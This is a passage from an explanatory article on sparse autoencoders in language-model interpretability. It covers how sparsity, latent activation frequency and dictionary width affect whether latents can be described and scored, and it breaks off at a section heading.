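# Can a representation be too sparse to be explained to humans?

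## What a sparse representation is and what an explanation of it must do

A sparse representation describes the activity inside a neural network as a short list of active units from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, build such representations because people find the raw activity hard to read. They hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or a scientific citation, so that the list describes what the network has detected in the text. A shorter list or a larger dictionary can help, but either can also produce units that fire so rarely, cover so little or miss so many cases that nobody can say what they stand for or trust an alarm that depends on them.

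### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, analyzes a small model in which one layer has 512 neurons. An activation in that layer is a vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron.

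Such a list is hard to read neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. "Blue" would be a fair label for a neuron that had a large value whenever the text mentioned the colour blue and a value near zero otherwise. But no short label fits a neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

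They therefore began to look for concepts in directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". On this view, an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each scaled by its strength. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might combine directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". However, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite a good deal of evidence that some concepts take curved or many-dimensional shapes instead.

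A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks exceed this limit through superposition, which means storing concepts along directions that are almost at right angles. Superposition causes interference, so when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. If only a few concepts are active at any moment, the interference stays small and the network can filter most of it out. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but when they were rarely active, it stored more than two, along directions that were not all at right angles.

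*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three colours lie 120 degrees apart in a plane: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, lands at (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, because the vertical parts of green and blue cancel and the horizontal parts give 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The point alone therefore does not determine the colour. If at most two of the three colours can be active, only the dark red fits, but the code can no longer express salmon or white, which need all three.

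Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of the same result for larger dictionaries. When n concepts have suitably spread directions in d dimensions, a simple one-step decoder very probably identifies which concepts are active, as long as the expected number of active concepts is at most on the order of d / log n.

Whether large language models work this way is unsettled. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons for every concept. They also mention recent findings that some neurons are more readable than people expected from the theory.

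### The sparse autoencoder

The idea of describing a signal by a few entries from a large dictionary is older than language models. Neuroscientists suggested decades ago that brains encode information with few active units. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images this way and found that the pieces resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the idea to activations. It is a small network in two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, a vector of d numbers, and computes a code f with M entries:

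f = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of directions, and f holds the weights. The M units of the code are called latents, and M is the width of the SAE, usually many times d. A latent may or may not have a meaning. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the latent and the concept it is supposed to track. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two, which avoids much confusion.

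Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small on average, often over billions of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how much of the code is in use, and λ sets how heavily that use is penalized. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ switches off more latents and loses information, while a smaller λ improves the reconstruction but makes the code harder to interpret.

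Without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly and still be as hard to read as the neurons. With 2d latents, for example, it could give each neuron one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- L1 training uses the sum of the latents' values as S(f), because a plain count of active latents gives gradient descent nothing to follow, and as a side effect it shrinks values that ought to stay large.
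- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-4, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries on each token.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get a single active latent and others more than 80.
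- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold below which its value becomes zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

The person training an SAE can set the average number of active latents directly with TopK or BatchTopK. With L1 or JumpReLU, they set λ and measure the resulting average, so reaching a target can take several training runs.

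None of these losses contains a term for meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats it as basic that training favours good reconstruction and few active latents, and that separate tests are needed to tell whether the latents match anything a person would recognise.

### Three meanings of "too sparse"

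People who complain that a representation is too sparse may have any of three quantities in mind.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. If L0 is too low, a typical token involves more concepts than there are active latents.

A single latent's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires. If this share is too low, there may be too few examples of the latent firing for anyone to see a pattern.

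Granularity is the breadth of what a latent stands for. "Algebra" is narrower than "mathematics", and a dictionary can divide concepts further until a latent stands for one word in one kind of sentence. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could assign a separate latent to every point in activation space. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with the lowest possible L0, but it would be a lookup table with no structure.

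L0 and activation frequency come from the same table of ones and zeros. Give every token in a corpus of N tokens a row and every latent a column, and write 1 wherever the latent is active on the token. The total of all the ones, divided by N, is the average row total, which is L0. But each column total divided by N is the activation frequency p of that latent, and adding up the columns must give the same grand total. Hence

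p(1) + p(2) + … + p(M) = L0

and, dividing by the number of latents,

mean activation frequency = L0 / M

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for every SAE however its makers trained it and however its latents correlate.

Two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models, show what follows. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examine one with a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 59. Its mean activation frequency is 59 / 16,384 = 0.0036, so the average latent fires on about 0.36% of tokens, or 1 in 278. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, examine one with a width of 1 million and an L0 of 107. There the mean is 107 / 1,000,000, or about 1 token in 9,300. (The exact width is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which makes it 1 in 9,800.)

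The wider SAE is less sparse by L0, with almost twice as many latents active on each token, but about 34 times sparser by activation frequency. Wide dictionaries have latents that rarely activate, and raising L0 could not have avoided this. Keeping the mean frequency at 0.36% in a dictionary 64 times wider would have required 64 × 59 = 3,776 active latents per token, while the SAEs that Tian and colleagues compare at this layer have about 20 to 200.

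Most latents fire less often than the mean. Lieberum and colleagues counted firings over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for SAEs of several widths on the larger Gemma 2 9B. Most latents fired at low frequencies, which fell further as the width grew, while a small cluster still fired extremely often. That cluster accounts for a large part of the fixed average number of latents active per token, which leaves less for the rest. If, for illustration, 40 of the 16,384 latents above fired on half of all tokens, they would account for 20 of the 59 active on an average token. The other 16,344 would share the remaining 39, so their mean firing rate would be 0.24%, compared with 0.36% for all latents.

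Dead latents, which no longer fire, also count towards the width. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no steps to prevent it. With countermeasures, 7% died in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

Granularity has no such formula. Within one family of concepts, a narrower latent fires less often, since every passage about algebra is also about mathematics. Across families, the narrower latent can fire more often. A latent for the word "the" is about as narrow as a latent can be and fires constantly, while one for maritime law covers a wide field and rarely fires on ordinary text.

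### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of a latent is a description such as "harmful requests". A person or another language model usually writes it after reading passages on which the latent fires. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the latent's behaviour, and researchers score it by how well it predicts when the latent fires on new text.

A person needs the description to explain at least what it means when the latent fires. Precision measures this as the fraction of the latent's firings where the concept is present. Recall is the fraction of the concept's occurrences where the latent fires.

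Precision and recall can differ widely. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and a latent labeled "harmful requests" fires on 40 messages, 38 of them harmful. Its precision is 38/40, or 95%, but its recall is 38/100, or 38%. Anyone who reads only those 40 messages will think the label is excellent, because they won't see the 62 harmful messages on which the latent did not fire. Tian and colleagues make the same point about the usual practice of studying activating examples, which don't show what a latent fails to do.

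High precision may be enough for a researcher who is exploring what a model represents. A safety monitor, meaning a system that watches a model for signs of trouble, also depends on what can be concluded when a latent is inactive. In the example, the latent is inactive on 9,960 messages, of which 62 are harmful. A message has a 1% chance of being harmful before the latent is checked and a 0.62% chance if the latent is inactive, so inactivity provides little reassurance. Inactivity also doesn't show that the model lacks the information, since other latents may carry it, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note.

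Sparsity affects both precision and recall. Chanin and colleagues tested latents that seemed to track the first letter of a word. These latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with high L0.

These definitions treat the latent as a detector of the concept. Some papers instead treat the explanation as a detector of the latent's firing, which swaps precision and recall. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but whose explanation covers every "stop". They say the explanation has good recall and poor precision. If the latent is treated as the detector, it has perfect precision and poor recall.

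Some latents may be hard to explain for reasons that have little to do with sparsity. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently reuse units of information that people have no word for. So a failed explanation does not by itself prove that the dictionary is too fine or the list too short.

### Why researchers want sparsity

The strongest reason to require sparsity is the one in the colour example. Bricken and colleagues rewrote activations of 512 numbers in terms of 4,096 latents. This gives eight times as many unknowns as equations, so there are generally infinitely many solutions. We can hope to pick out one only by requiring most of the unknowns to be zero.

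The requirement also fits the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while any single sentence or image contains very few. It helps the reader too, who can look through 59 active latents on a token but not 16,384.

The latents that Bricken and colleagues obtained were often readable, and mostly easier to interpret than the neurons. If such a decomposition is sound, researchers can trace an output to the latents behind it, edit those latents to change the model's behaviour, or watch for a particular latent. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful for discovery, because the dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. They concede that simpler methods often do better when the concept is known in advance.

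Gao and colleagues measured more directly how sparsity affects explanation, using SAEs on the small model GPT-2. They generated explanations automatically, as short patterns of tokens, and found that these generally fitted best when the dictionary was large and few latents were active at once. They also checked how well the best single latent matched each of 61 known distinctions, such as the sentiment of a text or its language. This match improved as more latents were allowed to be active, until the code became dense.

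## Checking whether a latent fires often enough to be explained

Describing a latent requires passages on which it fires, and the text searched may contain none if the latent fires only once in ten million tokens. Searching more text helps if the latent tracks something rare. But some latents stay unexplained no matter how many examples are available, and some of these fire constantly.

### Writing and scoring a description

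Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that writes and scores descriptions for whole dictionaries of latents. They ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, a second language model read 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked, and wrote a short description. They put the cost at $200 for a million latents.

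A judge, which can be a person or a model, then does one of several tasks on new text:

- In detection, the judge reads the description and picks out the snippets in which the latent should fire somewhere.
- In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places.
- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. This costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing.
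- Intruder detection needs no description. The judge sees four snippets on which the latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and looks for the odd one out.

Paulo and colleagues tested detection and fuzzing on equal numbers of snippets where the latent fired and where it didn't, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 latents scored about as well as the model-written ones, at 0.74 and 0.75, so a better writer would probably not have raised the scores much.

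In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did the intruder detection task themselves on 56 latents from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. On the strongest tenth of firings, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%, so most had a pattern that a person could see, whether or not a short sentence could express it.

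### Agreement between human and model judges

Nobody can read millions of latents, so nearly all published scores come from model judges. These scores help show whether a latent can be explained to humans only if people would have judged similarly.

In *C2R*, a paper about a new way to train SAEs, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to repeat GPT-5-mini's work on 30 latents. For each latent, each annotator read 15 snippets, wrote a description and predicted whether the latent would fire in 15 new snippets (450 predictions per person). GPT-5-mini's predictions for single snippets matched theirs 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the scores that people and the model gave to each latent was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

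Both figures need careful interpretation. In Jin and colleagues' printed example, only five or six of the 15 test snippets fit the description, so a judge who always answered "no" would be right on about 60% of them. The correlation is lower partly because the scores are close together. The SAE types in the paper average between 0.88 and 0.92, and with 15 snippets a single answer changes a latent's score by almost 0.07, so about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions are enough to change the ranking. A model judge can replace a person on a given snippet, but small differences between two latents' scores mean little.

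Other comparisons of scores give similar results. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. For intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.85 between people and the model, which did the same task. The people mostly found the latents easier to interpret than the model did. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests a system that rates the plausibility of its own explanations of latents. On 40 latents, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of two annotators. It agreed with them on 95.0% and 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. A different judge model agreed with 80.4% of the system's decisions.

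Human and model judges can also disagree. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a large language model separately judged 723 candidate latents for high-level concepts. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 accepted by both. So the model found 75% of the latents that the psychologists accepted, but they rejected 64% of the ones it accepted. Deciding whether a latent represents an abstract trait is much harder than deciding whether a snippet mentions a round object, and a safety monitor is more likely to need the harder judgement.

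The annotators in the study by Jin and colleagues also saw only latents with enough examples to fill the test, which needed 15 firings. The search covered 2 million tokens, so a latent had to fire on at least about 1 token in 133,000 to be included.

### How much text a rare latent needs

If a latent has activation frequency p, it fires about Np times in N tokens. Collecting k examples therefore takes about

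N = k / p

tokens. Fifteen examples of a latent that fires on one token in ten million take 15 / 0.0000001 = 150 million tokens. The table gives the figures for other frequencies. Its last column assumes 140 examples, because Paulo and colleagues used 40 to write a description and another 100 to test it.

| Activation frequency | Tokens for 15 examples | Tokens for 140 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 278 (average latent, width 16,384, L0 of 59) | 4,170 | 39,000 |
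| 1 in 9,800 (average latent, width 1 million, L0 of 107) | 147,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million | 14 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 150 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 15 billion | 140 billion |

These are averages, and chance matters when the counts are small. If firings are independent, a search of 150 million tokens has a 47% chance of finding fewer than 15 examples of the latent that fires once in ten million tokens. A 95% chance of finding at least 15 requires about 220 million tokens.

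Firings also tend to come in bursts. A latent for DNA sequences may fire on dozens of tokens in a row, and these count as only one example. If each passage contains c firings, finding k separate passages takes about kc / p tokens.

One pass over the text collects examples for every latent, since the code for each token lists all the latents active on it. 150 million tokens is also a small amount compared with the 8 billion tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE. A latent that fires on one in ten million tokens would fire about 800 times in those 8 billion. In this range, processing more text would mostly fix the shortage of examples.

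In practice people search much less text. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, 30% of the latents in the 131,000-wide SAE fired 200 times or fewer, or at most once in 50,000 tokens, and 15% never fired. A few very frequent latents make the average much higher. With an L0 between 30 and 66, depending on the layer, the latents in this SAE should fire 2,300 to 5,000 times on average.

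Much of the shortage came from the choice of text. Paulo and colleagues had cut their text into pieces of 256 tokens, while the SAE's makers trained it on pieces of 1,024. With the longer pieces, the share of latents that never fired fell from 15% to 5%. When they kept the short pieces but switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, that share fell to 1%, and the share that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%. So at least half of the latents that looked too rare to explain were rare only in the first sample.

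### What a handful of examples leaves open

Suppose a tenth of a latent's firings don't fit the pattern that a reader sees in the rest. The chance that 15 random examples all fit the pattern is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. With 40 examples, it drops to 1.5%. If 15 random examples all fit, up to 18% of the latent's firings could still not fit, at 95% confidence.

One latent in the study by Jin and colleagues has 15 examples, including a round bowl, a circular crater and a hoop, and the model described it as firing on words for round or circular shapes. One test snippet mentions the eleventh round of a motorcycle racing season. The 15 examples don't show whether the latent responds only to the shape or partly to the word "round".

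The quality of a description also depends on which firings it is based on. Paulo and colleagues discuss a latent whose strongest firings all concern buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. A description based on those firings scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range of strengths also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a description based on them scored 0.93. The wider sample gave a worse description of another latent. Its strongest firings were clearly about food and leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. Random firings led the model to write a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. With a rare latent, the reader can't choose between samples and has to use whatever firings the search found.

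Still, the average loss from having few examples is small. Descriptions written from 10 examples had a median detection score of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for 40 examples and 0.73 for 60. But these latents had at least 100 further firings for testing the descriptions. If a latent fired only 15 times in all, someone could perhaps write a decent description but would have almost no firings left to check it against.

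Snippets on which the latent doesn't fire also make the test less reliable when they are chosen at random. Suppose a latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose. Random text rarely contains mathematics, so the description "mathematical text" would pass the test as easily as the correct one. Paulo and colleagues point out that random snippets therefore can't show whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in one context, and that the problem grows as latents become rarer and more specific.

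The usual test can make a poor description look accurate. Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 100,000, and its description fits all of those tokens but also 1 in 1,000 of the others. In 10 million tokens, the description fits 100 real firings and about 10,000 other tokens, so about 99% of the tokens it picks out are false positives. But if a judge sees only 100 snippets where the latent fires and 100 where it doesn't, each 32 tokens long, the silent snippets contain just 3,200 tokens. The description fits about three of those by mistake, so it scores 98%.

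Weighting the snippets by their actual frequency doesn't solve this. Bricken and colleagues tried it, and almost all the weight went to text on which the latent doesn't fire. A description could then score well by predicting no activation nearly everywhere, while even a small rate of false positives ruined the score. Their ordinary test used harder snippets. Of the 60, 20 showed the latent's top-activating tokens in other contexts, which is the comparison needed for the "the" example.

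### The ultralow density cluster

Early results seemed to show that rare latents are unreadable. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired in 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups when they measured how readable the latents were. In another of their SAEs, the latents formed two clusters by activation frequency, one around 1 in 100,000 tokens and the other, which they called the ultralow density cluster, around 1 in 10 million. When they read the latents informally, they could interpret almost all of those in the more frequent cluster and almost none in the ultralow density cluster.

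A replication by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, which Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, suggested that the rarity was not to blame. More than half of the latents in his SAE formed such a cluster, and nearly all the latents in the cluster had the same encoder vector, the row of E that determines when a latent fires. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared when he trained with a different random seed, and he couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster formed along a different one.

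In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), a series of preliminary research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan suggest that these latents never learned a useful direction to add to the reconstruction. Whenever such a latent fires, training weakens whatever made it fire. A few of the model's neurons are slightly active on almost all text, and because this SAE subtracts a constant from its input, those neurons give the encoder a nearly constant value. The encoder can weight them so that they act as a negative bias, which makes the latent fire less. All the failing latents drift towards this same solution, which would explain why they share a direction. On this view, the cluster is a side effect of the L1 penalty, which suppresses latents before they become useful.

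If that's right, these latents are both rare and unreadable because they have no function, and a longer search would only find more examples with nothing in common. The other cluster is better evidence of whether rarity itself makes latents unreadable, and its latents were readable even though they fired only about once per 100,000 tokens.

Frequency alone can't always separate failed latents from rare but meaningful ones. Bricken and colleagues found that the two groups often overlap in frequency in wide SAEs with a strong L1 penalty. The researchers could still distinguish the groups by also looking at each latent's bias (the constant the encoder adds) and how well its encoder vector matches its decoder direction.

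### Concepts too rare to get a latent

A concept can also be so rare that no latent forms for it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied this with three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token and had a model describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

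Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of living latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million living latents, so its threshold was slightly below 1 in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion living latents for an even chance.

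Concepts at the threshold are named far less often than the average latent fires. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the average living latent fired on at most about 300 / 12 million of tokens, or 1 in 40,000. A latent that fired only on the name of a threshold concept would fire 300 times less often, on about 1 token in 12 million, so finding 15 examples of it would take about 180 million tokens.

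Such latents are also easy to mistake for dead ones. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary met that definition. But a latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in such a sample, so some of the latents they counted as dead may just have been rare.

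The test relies on descriptions, so it counts a latent with a vague description as missing. Searching for a name also overcounts words with a second meaning, such as "lead". The SAEs' training text resembled the model's, so the result doesn't show which of the two training texts matters.

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argued that without a breakthrough, it may be impossible to resolve concepts below a certain frequency. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model would seem to contain at least a hundred times more concepts than anyone had found, each of them much rarer. Olah compared these concepts to dark matter and suggested that they may be the great majority of what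 a network represents, though individually less important.

With 1.2 billion latents, a hundred times 12 million, the rarest would by the threshold rule track concepts found about once in 1.2 billion tokens. Collecting 15 examples of one such concept would take about 18 billion tokens. Needing that much text would be a serious obstacle to both training and explanation.

The argument assumes that each thing the model knows has its own direction, which may be wrong. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The model could likewise represent a coffee shop as a combination of more common concepts, in which case no latent is missing. They also found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. The other boroughs might have directions that the SAE failed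 to learn, or they might have no directions of their own.

### Whether frequent latents are easier to describe

Examples are easy to collect for latents that fire often: one that fires on a tenth of all tokens will fire about 15 times in 150 tokens. If a lack of examples were the main difficulty, these latents would be the easiest to explain.

An SAE can look better on reconstruction and L0 together and still be harder to explain, because L0 doesn't show how unevenly firing is spread across latents. Researchers at Anthropic replaced the L1 penalty with one that stops shrinking activations once they are strong. The new SAEs preserved more of the model's performance at the same L0, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to an increase in very frequent latents, some of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. They tried hard to fix the problem but couldn't.

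Comparing SAEs of different widths supports the same conclusion. Paulo and colleagues scored two SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with broadly similar L0, one with 131,000 latents and one with 16,000. The wider SAE's average latent fires roughly eight times less often, but its descriptions scored slightly better, with medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.73 and 0.70. Part of the gain may come from the random snippets on which the latent doesn't fire, which make the test easier for narrow latents. The scores also leave out latents that fire too rarely to test, which Tian and colleagues had to exclude as well when they studied rewordings.

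*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) can be relevant here, but its evidence is weaker. It studies Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure from amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 latents from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency, and 17 of them (12%) passed an intruder test with a model as judge. They chose this range after an earlier sampling method gave a null result, so the pass rate isn't a fair test of whether rarity helps. "Low frequency" is also relative to the SAE, and this one has 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time, so its average latent fires on one amino acid in eight.

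The judge was mostly checking whether the highlighted amino acids were the same. A simple rule that looked only at those amino acids passed 16 of the same 17 latents. This is the same problem as with "the", and Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with matching amino acids. They could still confirm precise meanings for some narrow latents against databases. One responded to a three-part motif found in certain enzymes, firing on 9 of its 23 occurrences among 196,175 amino acids.

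Some latents are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text they fire on, so more examples of that text wouldn't help. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text it fires on has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. Across the latents they tested, those with poor fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to explain.

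### Telling a short search from a bad latent

If a latent never fires in a search of N tokens, its frequency is probably below 3 / N, at 95% confidence. After ten million tokens, this upper limit is 3 in 10 million, so the latent could be dead or could fire once in ten million tokens. After 150 million tokens, the limit is 1 in 50 million.

The easiest next step is to repeat the search on text like the SAE's training data, split into pieces of the same length. If this finds new examples that share a pattern, the problem was the original search. If the new examples share no pattern, the encoder vector is worth checking. A rare latent whose encoder vector closely matches those of many other rare latents is probably a training failure, which only a change in training will fix. An intruder test works well at this stage because each trial needs only four firings.

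For a latent that already fires on one token in a hundred, further searching is a waste of money. Someone can still try describing the latent's effect on the output, or check whether the judge is making mistakes. Jedryszek and Crook's judge got only 17% of easy control cases right when limited to 16 tokens of output, but 97% when limited to 512.

A dictionary may not contain a latent for a particular concept, so a person looking for one can first count how often the concept appears in the training text. If it appears once in 100 million tokens, the threshold rule suggests that the dictionary would need about 100 million living latents, more than eight times as many as in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained.

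## Deciding how finely concepts should be divided

Widening a dictionary to represent a rare concept also changes how it represents common ones. Several narrower latents often replace the latent for a broad concept, which researchers call feature splitting. The narrower latents may describe the model more accurately, or they may be arbitrary divisions that take longer to read and explain nothing new.

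### One latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several widths on the same small model. Their best-known case concerns base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The one with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

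Two of the three were easy to interpret, since one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. The third followed no obvious rule. The first clue was a token it responded to strongly, "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When the researchers decoded the strings, they found stretches of ordinary text in this latent's top examples but none in those of the other two. A reader who didn't think to decode the strings would have called the latent unexplainable, even though it had a clear meaning.

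In one of the wider dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in its own contexts. Latents for "the" also differ in what they lead the model to predict. One from the narrowest dictionary, for "the" in mathematical prose, makes next words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A more specific latent, for "the" in machine learning prose, does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". From one dictionary width to the next, some latents split while others merge, so the divisions don't form a neat tree.

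Splitting also makes each piece rarer. If a latent that fires on 1 token in 1,000 splits into 100 equal pieces, each fires on 1 in 100,000, and finding the same number of examples takes 100 times as much text.

### Finding the pieces with probes

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with k-sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that may use only k latents. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a probe to recognise tokens that start with it, using a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. They kept the k latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

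F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They then raised k by one. If F1 rose by more than 0.03, they counted the extra latent as another piece of the same concept.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 105, the concept "starts with L" is split between two latents, one that fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and one that fires on tokens starting with an upper-case "L". A probe for this concept had a much higher F1 score when it could use both latents instead of one. For the letter N, adding a second latent made little difference to the score. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs examined, splits were more common at lower L0.

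To see where the jump comes from, suppose both latents have perfect precision and 60% of the L tokens are lower-case. The lower-case latent alone has a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75, while the two latents together have an F1 of 1.

By the same arithmetic, the test misses small pieces of a concept. If the last piece covers less than about 6% of the concept's cases, adding it raises F1 by less than 0.03, which is too little for the test to count it. If a concept breaks into 100 equal pieces, each one adds less than 0.02, so the test detects no split. The method therefore suits concepts that divide into a few large pieces, but it would probably fail on the hundred latents for "the". It also needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have the concept in mind.

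### Whether the pieces are real units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model itself has a very large number of narrow units, and that it packs similar units close together because they have similar effects on its output. Units that fire on full stops, for example, should all predict a space and a capital letter. A small dictionary has too few latents for all the units, so each latent represents a cluster of them. A larger dictionary separates the cluster into its members.

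Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that many narrow latents are composites. In this view, the model has broad units such as "the word 'the'" and "mathematical prose", and the SAE fuses them because the result is sparser. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and both are active with a strength of 1. With separate latents, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41. Jin and colleagues prove that both L1 and TopK favour such solutions when the reconstruction is equally good. With TopK, fusing two latents leaves room for another among the k active ones.

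Composites can also crowd out other concepts. In Till's example, a model has two common concepts and a rare one, and the SAE has three latents. The SAE may use one latent for each common concept on its own and the third for the two together, which leaves none for the rare concept. The number of possible composites grows quickly with the number of concepts. Three colours and three shapes need six latents if two can be active at once, but nine if only one can be active. With ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers are 20 and 100.

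If the narrow units are real, splitting should stop once the dictionary is wide enough, and each unit should do something in the model that its neighbours don't. If they are composites, they should decompose into a few shared components. In that case, splitting should continue as long as there are new combinations to learn, and the broad latents should return when more latents are allowed to be active at once.

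### Taking latents apart

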